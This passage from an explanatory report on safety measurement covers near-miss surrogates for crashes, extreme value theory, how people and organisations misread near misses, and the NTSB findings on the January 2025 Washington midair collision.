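An analyst watching the video could discard the hard braking for a shadow, but an automatic trigger would count it. The last two rows, the deliberate squeeze and the sleeping driver, are harder to tell apart, and all three rules treat them alike. Yet only the sleeping driver was saved by luck. The drivers in the lane were watching the gap and could have stopped. They probably would have if it had been 30 centimetres narrower, while the sleeping driver would have crashed.

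A better rule would therefore consider what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different and the drivers had responded as they normally do. Applying it requires a model of the drivers, and the model may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty for a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. Once the car has braked, someone has to use data recorded beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Engineers have done this for self-driving cars on public roads, and have modelled how other road users might have responded, but the answer still depends on the model.

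The type of failure matters because a needless stop and a missed danger are both failures of the monitor, but their consequences are very different. Salako and Muhammad show that a log which records failures without their type can lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when the assessor tries to interpret the log cautiously.

### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

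Crashes are too rare to count, so researchers use *surrogate measures* in their place. One is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the speeds are equal, it is infinite, even when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and are only 10 metres apart.

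*On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives a version of time to collision that includes acceleration. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 5 m/s², they will collide in about 3.5 seconds unless the driver behind responds. For junctions, where vehicles meet at an angle, Liu and colleagues measure the distance between the vehicles' outlines along the direction of their relative motion and divide it by their relative speed.

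*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving the place where two paths cross and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears a car's lane 4.0 seconds into a recording and the car reaches the same spot at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It requires no prediction, because both events happened. But it includes the effect of any evasive action, so it may be long even after an emergency. Suppose a driver who is 2 seconds from hitting the cyclist brakes hard, and the car reaches the spot 4 seconds after the cyclist has left. The post-encroachment time is then 4 seconds, and only the time to collision shows how close they came to a crash.

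Neither measure takes account of grip. In the example with a time to collision of 3 seconds, the car behind has to lose its extra 10 m/s before the 30-metre gap closes. If its driver brakes at once and the car in front holds its speed, this takes a deceleration of about 1.7 m/s². That is 24% of the braking available on the dry road in the first section, 85% on the slippery one and 113% on ice, where braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. Engineers call the ratio of required to available deceleration the *brake threat number*. Unlike time to collision, which measures how close the car is to the impact, it measures how close the car is to the point where braking can no longer prevent one.

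### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Even a good surrogate measure gives a count of near misses, not a crash rate. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of these measures, makes this point and describes a statistical remedy, *extreme value theory*. Civil engineers use it to design sea walls. They may have ten years of sea-level measurements but need a wall that will last a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it to levels not yet observed. For traffic, the usual method has four steps.

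1. Find the smallest time to collision in each encounter and reverse its sign, so that higher values are more dangerous and a crash is at 0.
2. Choose a threshold, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters above it. These are the ones that came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.
3. Fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these encounters exceeded the threshold.
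4. Extend the curve to 0 and read off the probability of a crash.

If d is the distance from the threshold to a collision, here 1.5 seconds, the probability that an encounter past the threshold ends in a crash is

R = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer to a crash. The shape ξ describes how this changes further out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−d/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme events more probable than that, and a negative ξ sets a limit beyond which their probability is zero. Multiplying R by the number of encounters past the threshold in a year gives the expected number of crashes per year.

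Researchers use the generalized Pareto distribution because, for a wide range of distributions, values above a high enough threshold approximately follow it, much as averages of many measurements approximately follow a bell curve. They need to know only the two numbers that describe the tail, σ and ξ, not the distribution of ordinary encounters. But the result depends heavily on ξ. The table is for a junction with 100 encounters closer than 1.5 seconds each year and a σ of 0.3 seconds.

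| ξ | Chance that an encounter ends in a crash | Crashes per year | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.7 | 7 months |
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.67 | 18 months |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 0.10 | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | No crashes |

With 100 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a year of data could be consistent with more than one of these rows. Raising the threshold would keep only the encounters most like crashes, but the smaller sample would make ξ even less certain. Lowering it would provide more data, but the curve might no longer fit.

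The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent and come from the same distribution, which is only roughly true because real traffic mixes rain, darkness and rush hours. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) relaxes the assumption by letting the distribution vary with the site and the motion of the vehicles. It uses near misses recorded by the sensors on Waymo's cars, and the 2026 review describes its application to six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The estimates concern the risk of traffic on those roads, not of Waymo's driving software in particular.

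The most important assumption is that crashes are the far end of the same distribution as near misses. This is plausible for drivers who see a danger and brake late, because some of them will brake even later and crash. It is much less plausible for drivers who are asleep, because their crashes are not more extreme versions of an alert driver's close calls, and data from alert drivers may contain no information about them.

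The choice of measure also affects the result. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure tied to the collision with one tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, and found the second more robust. One possible reason is that drivers brake hard well before the time to collision reaches zero, which changes the shape of the distribution in the range where it has to be extrapolated.

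The same researchers then tested the method on 250,000 kilometres of human driving. By the rule of three, that distance without a collision could exclude only rates above one per 83,000 kilometres. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, they found that the extrapolated rate was reasonable compared with statistics for rear-end crashes. However, fitting the curve only to the few most extreme events made the drivers look much safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their being trained test drivers. That may well be true, but it means the crash statistics are only a loose test of the method, because the researchers did not know these drivers' real crash rate.

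In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) have since applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars. They combine several criteria to choose the threshold, and estimate the mean time between failures for assisted and automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues, who reviewed ways to reduce test driving, consider extreme value methods very promising because they need much less driving than waiting for failures. But they found no established criteria for choosing the measure, and concluded that no method they examined could fully replace road tests.

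Simulators can supply near misses for a junction before it is built. Liu and colleagues tested this on five existing junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. At each junction, they simulated the morning peak hour five times with a standard set of driving rules and five times with a machine-learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then extrapolated from the simulated near misses to predict crashes, and compared the predictions with crashes police recorded between 2021 and 2023. The machine-learning model's predictions were in line with the records, while those from the standard rules were not meaningful.

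The machine-learning model also produced crashes, but counting these directly gave poor predictions. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because models have very few crashes to learn from in even the largest sets of driving data. The model's near misses were more realistic than its crashes. Still, agreement with the police records at so few sites is a weak test. By the formula Liu and colleagues use, a junction with six crashes in three years could have a true rate between 0.7 and 4.4 a year.

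### Near-miss counts checked against crashes

Guo and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using data on crashes and near-crashes among the same drivers. The data came from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary driving continuously with cameras and motion sensors and captured 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, counting any measurable contact as a crash. For each additional near-crash a driver had, the expected number of crashes rose by a factor of 1.23.

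The frequencies of near-crashes and crashes across weather, light and road conditions also had a nearly perfect linear relationship. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people do most of their driving in clear weather, and both kinds of event would be most frequent then even if they had nothing else in common.

When Guo and colleagues combined near-crashes with crashes, their estimates of how much a factor such as drowsiness raises the risk became more precise but always smaller. To see how this can happen, suppose that attentive drivers get into 100 dangerous situations and crash in 10 of them. Over the same distance, distracted drivers get into 200 and crash in 40, because they also react later. Distraction then quadruples the number of crashes but only doubles the combined number of crashes and near-crashes. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend treating the combined estimate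 as a lower bound.

Phones and connected cars now allow comparisons on a much larger scale. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, counted hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. They compared the rates with ten years of police-reported crashes, adjusting for traffic volume, road type, ramps and other features. Roads with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both states. Hard braking was also easier to observe, appearing on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did.

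However, the relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California, other things being equal. With so many roads, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The model may also understate the relationship by controlling for ramps, since merging traffic probably causes both hard braking and crashes. At one freeway merge in California, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state, and there were more than 80 crashes in ten years.

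The braking data covered only September 2025, while the crash data covered the previous decade. Li and colleagues point out that the comparison can therefore capture only stable features, such as road layout and local driving habits. It supports using hard braking to find dangerous places, but provides little evidence about whether a particular driver's hard stop nearly became a serious crash.

### Whether near-crashes and serious crashes have the same causes

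In *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015), Ronald Knipling, an American specialist in truck safety, argued that near misses and other minor events often have different causes from serious accidents. He was objecting to the assumption behind the *Heinrich triangle*, a diagram with a few serious accidents at the top and many minor events at the base. The triangle is often taken to mean that all of these events have the same causes, so that preventing the minor ones would prevent the serious ones too.

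In a study of truck drivers that Knipling cites, the driver made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of the recorded events, compared with 43.8% of crashes in a national sample of truck crashes that killed or injured someone. A sleeping truck driver was the immediate cause of 0.1% of the recorded events but 3.8% of the crashes. Some of the measures even moved in the opposite direction to crash risk. One study found more near misses when drivers were less drowsy, and another found the fewest in the hours before dawn, when crashes caused by sleep are most common.

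Knipling also found large differences between the crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car data. More than half of the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 8% of the near-crashes. Across 54 types of triggering event, such as an object in the road, the correlation between crashes and near-crashes was only 0.18. Most of the crashes were minor, and only 12 were reported to the police.

In the 100-Car data, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires evasive action and so tends to exclude drivers who never react. Guo and colleagues argue that a missing reaction determines how a dangerous situation ends but does not cause it. Knipling answers that in the truck crash study, absent or faulty reactions accounted for 65% of the known driver errors that led immediately to a crash.

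Both points are compatible, because near misses are good evidence about the chance of getting into a dangerous situation but much poorer evidence about the chance of failing to recover from one. In every near miss, someone recovered or was lucky. Knipling's objection therefore seems largely right for serious crashes, where sleep and missed dangers matter a great deal.

Minor crashes may also be a poor guide to serious ones. In 2012, head-on collisions in which a passenger vehicle crossed the centre of the road made up 0.2% of US truck crashes with only property damage but 17.7% of fatal ones. A lower rate of minor crashes, for human or automated drivers, may therefore not mean a proportionally lower rate of deaths. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) found a severe mismatch between crashes and near-crashes in which drivers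 in the 100-Car study struck, or nearly struck, the vehicle ahead. They concluded that, in this case, the crashes had little relevance for improving safety. A mismatch alone does not show which set of events is the better guide to serious harm.

Knipling still accepts that near misses can help predict which drivers will crash. He cites a correlation of 0.21 from the 100-Car study, although that number is the regression coefficient behind the factor of 1.23. He also accepts comparisons between closely matched events, such as hard braking and rear-end collisions in traffic. For wider claims, he proposes that researchers first define the serious crashes they want to prevent, then select and weight near misses until their circumstances match those of the crashes.

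Researchers have since tried to sort near misses by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a later and larger American driving study and compared them with crashes and normal driving. It concluded that near-crashes can be useful for studying crashes of moderate and high severity, but that extreme crashes need more research. This answers part of Knipling's objection, but it is still uncertain whether near-crashes are useful for studying the most harmful crashes.

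Automated vehicles pose a further problem because the sensors that guide the car often also supply the data on near misses. Åsljung notes that nobody had yet established how errors in these sensors affect the extrapolation, or whether a method tested on human drivers also works for automated ones. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, its log contains no time to collision for that pedestrian, however close the car passes. A car that often fails to detect pedestrians could therefore record fewer near misses than one that detects them and brakes. Roadside cameras and drones can provide an independent record, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes two studies from 2025 that applied extreme value theory to such recordings.

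## How people and organisations read near misses and uneventful success

A record of near misses improves safety only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Suppose a driver begins a new commute and thinks the route is equally likely to be dangerous, with 10 near misses per 1,000 trips, or safer, with 1. In the first 100 trips, the driver has one near miss. The chance of exactly one is about 37% if the route is dangerous and 9% if it is safer. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the evidence, so the probability that the route is dangerous rises from 50% to about 80%. With no near misses, that probability would have fallen to 29%.

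The driver also had no crash, but this is very weak evidence that the route is safe. If there is one crash for every 100 near misses on either route, the chance of completing 100 trips without a crash is 99.0% on the dangerous route and 99.9% on the safer one. That evidence alone lowers the probability that the route is dangerous from 50% to 49.8%. The driver should therefore be more worried after the near miss than before it, even though it ended well.

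### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people respond this way. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, but participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

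In a second set of studies, participants ran the daily operations of a Mars rover whose wheels might be damaged. All of them saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, according to the Dillon and Tinsley supplement. That group chose the riskier option more readily than the control group.

This could have been rational if the near misses were evidence that the wheels were tougher than the data suggested. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. *Close encounters*, a later article by Dillon on disasters, suggests that near misses instead change people's sense of the danger or the consequences.

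If that is right, a test of calibration would miss the problem. Under the rule from the section on calibration, a precaution that costs 10 units is worth taking against a loss of 1,000 whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, so someone who puts the chance at 2% takes it. If a near miss makes the loss feel like 400, the threshold rises to 2.5%, and the same person skips the precaution even though their probability estimate is still accurate.

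Near misses don't always have this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Some participants knew little about the hazard, while others were experts. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

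Dillon calls these *resilient* and *vulnerable* near misses. The names describe how people interpret an event, and the same event can often be read either way. If a car drifts onto the verge and the driver steers back, the driver may conclude that the car is easy to recover or that a cyclist on the verge would have died. Mentioning the cyclist makes the possible harm harder to ignore, although it adds no information about how often cars drift. Dillon therefore recommends that public warnings include details like the cyclist as well as probabilities.

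### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The experiments mostly measured choices in imagined situations, and people may behave differently when their own lives are at stake. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents had evacuated for the first, which missed the state, but this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about the second. The comparison is imperfect because a false alarm differs from a near miss, in which someone stays home and escapes harm by luck.

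Managers may affect whether an organisation recognises near misses or treats them as successes. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a BYU News article, describes an analysis of NASA's records of anomalies on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of the project. This correlation doesn't prove that the leaders' emphasis caused the difference.

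Drivers may forget near misses before they can misinterpret them. The psychologists Peter Chapman and Geoffrey Underwood estimated in 2000 that drivers no longer reported about 80% of their near-accidents after a delay of up to two weeks. A driver who forgets that many will remember their driving as safer than it was. For pilots and air traffic controllers, the best evidence here comes from an accident investigation, described below. It can show what they expected, but not how they would have behaved if their past experience had been different.

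### When a near miss is partly good news

Engineers may reasonably object that a near miss stopped by a designed defence is evidence that the defence works. Suppose a driver does not know how often their car's automatic emergency braking will be needed or how reliable it is. It may be needed either once or 10 times per 1,000 trips, with equal probability, and it may work either 50% or 99% of the time, also with equal probability. If every failure causes a crash, the driver should expect 1.40 crashes per 1,000 trips.

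In the next 100 trips, the brake is needed once and works. The expected number of emergencies rises from 5.5 to 8.2 per 1,000 trips, but the expected chance that the brake fails falls from 25.5% to 17.4%. Together these give an expected 1.44 crashes per 1,000 trips, only slightly more than before. But 100 trips with no emergency would have reduced the estimate to 0.92, so the near miss is still a worse sign than an uneventful record.

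The answer changes if chance prevented the crash. If the driver already knew that 25.5% of emergencies end in a crash, surviving one is no evidence of a better defence, and the estimate rises to 2.1 crashes per 1,000 trips. The same applies to a brake that engineers have already tested thousands of times, because one more success barely changes its estimated reliability, while the emergency still suggests that the road is more dangerous than expected. The objection therefore holds only when a real defence of uncertain reliability prevented the crash.

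### What people learn from uneventful experience

Most trips produce no near miss, so people also have to judge danger from long periods in which nothing goes wrong. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on each trip, then of 100 drivers who each make 500 trips, about 61 will never see it, 30 will see it once and 9 will see it more than once. If each driver estimated the rate from their own trips alone, the average estimate would be right, but most drivers would estimate zero and the rest would estimate at least twice the true rate.

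Psychologists distinguish *decisions from experience*, in which people learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly, from *decisions from description*, in which someone tells them the odds. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they learn from description and too little when they learn from experience. Small samples explain only part of this underweighting. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) reports that people can underweight rare events even when they repeatedly receive summaries that describe them. It also cites earlier work in which descriptions had the most effect on people with little experience. A warning may therefore work better on a new driver than on one who has driven safely for years.

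Pooling drivers' experience solves the sampling problem, because a thousand drivers with 500 trips each would together see the event about 500 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency well. A company with a large fleet can pool its data automatically, although Waymo's cars still entered construction zones repeatedly. The people who use the pooled figure also have to believe it over their own experience.

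A bad early experience can cause the opposite error. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot stove effect*. A learner who gives up after a bad outcome collects no more evidence, and so never corrects an estimate that is too pessimistic.

Suppose that a manoeuvre goes badly on 1 attempt in 10, and that learners abandon it after the first bad outcome. After ten attempts, about 65% will have given up. Someone who gave up after the first attempt has seen a failure rate of 100%, and someone who gave up after the fifth has seen 20%. The other 35% have had no failures and may conclude that the manoeuvre is safe. Almost nobody ends up with the correct figure of 10%. Learners who gave up can correct their estimate only by trying again, while those who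 have had no failures usually correct theirs when an attempt eventually goes badly.

Avoiding a manoeuvre is sometimes right even if the pilot has overestimated the danger, because avoiding a safe manoeuvre may lose only a little time, while repeating a dangerous one can be fatal. Avoidance is a bigger problem when it leaves the pilot out of practice at a skill needed in an emergency.

### How a deviation becomes normal

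In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can learn the wrong lesson from success. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle returned safely, and engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. When it happened again, they compared it with the earlier cases and accepted it again.

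Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers and managers used each safe return as part of the evidence for the next decision, so a departure from the original standard gradually became the new standard. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. This complements Rasmussen's model of drift by explaining why people in an organisation may not notice that they are approaching the limit of safe performance.

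The engineers had less evidence of safety than the run of successes suggested. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. The final launch was also colder than any before it, so even that limit might not have applied.

Tinsley has argued that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from but did not. This is plausible, but looking only at disasters doesn't show how often organisations with similar records avoid one, and the same limitation applies to Rasmussen's four accidents.

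### The Washington midair collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

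The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on a charted path called Route 4, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet beside the airport. The jet had been heading for the main runway, but the controller asked its crew to land instead on runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to that runway, and closer if it flew further out over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was about 78 feet above the route's limit, slightly more than the margin available under the best conditions.

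Controllers relied on *visual separation*, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. About two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet. But the crew had not received the word "circling", which meant that the jet would turn toward the other runway. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but a microphone keyed inside the helicopter blocked the instruction. The instructor again reported seeing the jet. Five aeroplanes were approaching in the dark, so the crew may have been looking at the wrong one.

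NTSB chair Homendy's statement *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which contains the board's full analysis, explains how earlier success could have made the conflict harder to notice. Controllers often used visual separation, and it had repeatedly worked, so the controller probably expected it to work again. The controller was also handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, with up to 12 aircraft on frequency. An automatic conflict alert sounded, but such alerts were common at the tower, with five in the last 18 minutes.

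### Close calls before the collision

Afterwards, investigators found warnings in several databases. The table gives the main counts from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which issues a *traffic advisory* to point out a nearby aircraft and a *resolution advisory* to tell the crew to climb or descend. A nautical mile is about 6,076 feet.

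| Source | What it counted near the airport | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
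| FAA near-collision database | Near midair collisions of all kinds | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 | 30 | 0.9 |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Near misses of all kinds | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline flight recorders | Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 1,332 |
| Airline flight recorders | Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | 20 |
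| Ground receivers | All resolution advisories within 10 nautical miles | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 | 183 |
| FAA automated risk system | Encounters flagged for review | Jun 2022–May 2025 | 874 | 291 |
| Radar | Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar | Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |
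| Radar | Aeroplane and helicopter on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 787 |
| Radar | Aeroplane and helicopter on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 67 |

The annual averages in the last two rows are based on the NTSB's monthly figures, which imply 62 months of data rather than the full 86. The categories overlap, so the totals cannot be added.

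The absence of a collision between October 2021 and December 2024 was weak evidence of safety. During those 39 months, airliners and helicopters passed within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. By the rule of three, 85 passes without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 3.5% per pass. At that risk, passes this frequent would lead to a collision roughly every 13 months. The true risk may have been far lower, but this record alone could not show it.

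Another set of radar data covered helicopter altitudes from January 2024 to the day after the collision. On the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights went above the permitted altitude at least once. Investigators found many of the same problems in pilots' and controllers' reports, including helicopters flying too high and poor radio communication. In April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers, and asked for better separation.

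### Why the counts disagreed

On 11 March 2025, the aviation news service FlightGlobal reported the early figures, which included the 15,214 and 85 close passes and at least one resolution advisory a month caused by a helicopter. Investigators later reported 15 resolution advisories a month and 5.6 passes within 500 feet. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) acknowledged that the initial and later estimates conflicted. The NTSB had formed a separate group, chaired by Price, to work out what each database contained.

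Most of the difference comes from what people counted. The figure of 15,214 includes aircraft more than a kilometre apart, while the 5.6 a month includes only those within 500 feet and comes from a different period and set of flights. The early figure for resolution advisories covered helicopter-related advisories found in airline recorder data. The later one covered every advisory within 10 nautical miles, whatever caused it. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 later cases. Of these, 56 involved helicopters, or about 2.3 a month, which is much closer to the early figure.

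The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it could not compare airports or follow a trend. The radar counts also did not show whether pilots had seen each other and were deliberately keeping apart, so the 15,214 encounters cannot all be called near misses. Visual separation was still not proof that an encounter was harmless, because the procedure could fail without either crew knowing.

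The airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, but this comparison was misleading. The airport looked safer than average partly because TCAS does not issue these advisories below 900 feet during descent, to avoid nuisance alarms. Helicopters passed beneath landing aircraft at those heights, so the measure excluded the most dangerous encounters.

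### Who recognised the danger

Some controllers interpreted the near misses correctly. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not adopt it. They also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at places where conflicts were likely. According to Homendy, the FAA refused because its chart rules reserved the term "hotspots" for hazards on the ground.

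The FAA's automated system flagged 874 encounters in three years, including some after the collision, but its reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. The agency's definition covers encounters in which two aircraft came within 500 feet and could have collided, and those in which a crew reported a collision hazard. Reviewers relied on individual judgement and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, although an encounter could comply with every rule and still leave very little margin.

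The Army knew even less. Its near-miss database had 24 reports from the five years before the collision and the weeks after it, but none from around the airport. The helicopter brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Military policy required a programme for analysing helicopter flight data, but the Army did not have one because nobody had funded it. Three pilots from the battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published altitude would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

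Vaughan's normalisation of deviance fits only part of this history. It resembles what happened in the tower, where staff had grown used to handling heavy traffic by "making it work" and supervisors no longer had to record why they had combined the helicopter and aeroplane positions. The altitude violations are different, because the Army did not know how common they were and so had never accepted them. Its pilots may not have known either, since a helicopter could be higher than its altimeter indicated.

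In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB attributes the accident first to the FAA. The agency had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review routes and data regularly, ignored recommendations to reduce the risk and relied too heavily on visual separation. The NTSB also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors. It approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026.

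Even without a record of near misses, anyone who compared the route's altitude with the glide path to runway 33 could have found the hazard, a margin of 75 feet. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter chart, which would have been a chance to make that comparison, but the agency could not produce evidence that anyone had done one.

### What reporting and flight data can repair

Confidential reporting lets pilots and controllers describe mistakes without fear of punishment. Their reports can explain why an event happened, which radar cannot. The April 2024 pilot, for example, had received no warning about the helicopter and never saw it. But people can only report what they notice, and research that the NTSB cites found that pilots often don't report because it takes effort, they fear the consequences or they doubt that anything will change. Investigators found little sign that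 fear was the problem in the Army brigade, so a promise of protection would probably not have been enough there.

More safety reports can mean more danger or just more willingness to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of risk. Important reports can also be hard to find. Of the 16,116 voluntary reports that airline pilots filed about the Washington airport, only 85 (0.5%) concerned close calls with helicopters. Someone had to search for the pattern, and neither the airline nor the FAA identified the danger before the collision.

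In *flight-data monitoring*, an operator routinely analyses recordings from its aircraft to find flights that went outside set limits, so discovery does not depend on anyone noticing a deviation. The Army would probably have discovered the altitude violations this way. But monitoring can find only what its data and thresholds allow. An operator's own recordings may not show how close another aircraft came, and the airlines' systems had little information about conflicts below 900 feet. The recordings can also be wrong. Investigators found that the pressure altitude from the Black Hawk appeared to be invalid, and the NTSB has asked the Army to check the accuracy of recorded flight data at least every 18 months.

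Combining the sources would offset some of these weaknesses. Radar can show where aircraft come close, flight recordings can show whether one of them is off course, and reports can explain what the crews believed. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. It has also asked the Army to start a flight-data programme and find out why its pilots do not file reports.

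An organisation may still fail to act. The controllers had identified the danger years earlier but could not get the route changed. The FAA closed part of Route 4 after the collision, but *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* (FOX 5 DC) describes another loss of separation between a Black Hawk and an airliner near the airport on 1 May 2025.

Sometimes people don't learn from a near miss because nobody tells them it happened. Airline crews receive a resolution advisory when a helicopter comes too close, but a helicopter without a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) gets no alert, so its pilot may never find out. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been triggering these advisories near Washington, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in such events while the data is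 still available.

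## Hazard perception and drivers' knowledge of their own skill

Like the helicopter pilots near Washington, drivers can have a near miss without finding out. A driver who passes a parked van without noticing the child behind it will remember the drive as uneventful if the child stays on the pavement.

*Hazard perception* is a driver's ability to anticipate, identify and react to dangerous situations on the road. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) lists components that include looking in the right places, recognising what an object might do, judging one's own ability to cope and deciding how much risk to accept. A driver who sees a hazard early may still respond late if they overestimate their ability to cope or accept too much risk.

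### How a video test works

Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026) built two hazard perception tests in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*. They filmed about 17 hours of driving and found 79 scenes in which the driver had to brake or swerve, then chose 18 clips from these for each test. In one clip, the car is in the middle lane of a motorway when a truck ahead signals and begins to move into that lane.

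In the traditional test, viewers click a mouse as soon as they see a hazard. Each clip has a scoring window, which opens when there is enough information to recognise the hazard and closes when it is too late to avoid a collision. The Czech windows lasted between 1.8 and 6.7 seconds. The earliest clicks score 5, later ones score less, and a viewer who does not click during the window scores 0. The official British test uses the same scale. If a five-second window is divided into five equal parts, a click after 0.8 seconds scores 5 and a click after 3.2 seconds scores 2. At 30 m/s, the car travels 72 metres between the two clicks.

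In a *hazard prediction test*, the screen goes black just as the hazard begins to develop, and viewers say what will happen next. In the Czech version, the motorway clip ends after the truck's indicator has flashed twice, and viewers choose from four possible continuations.

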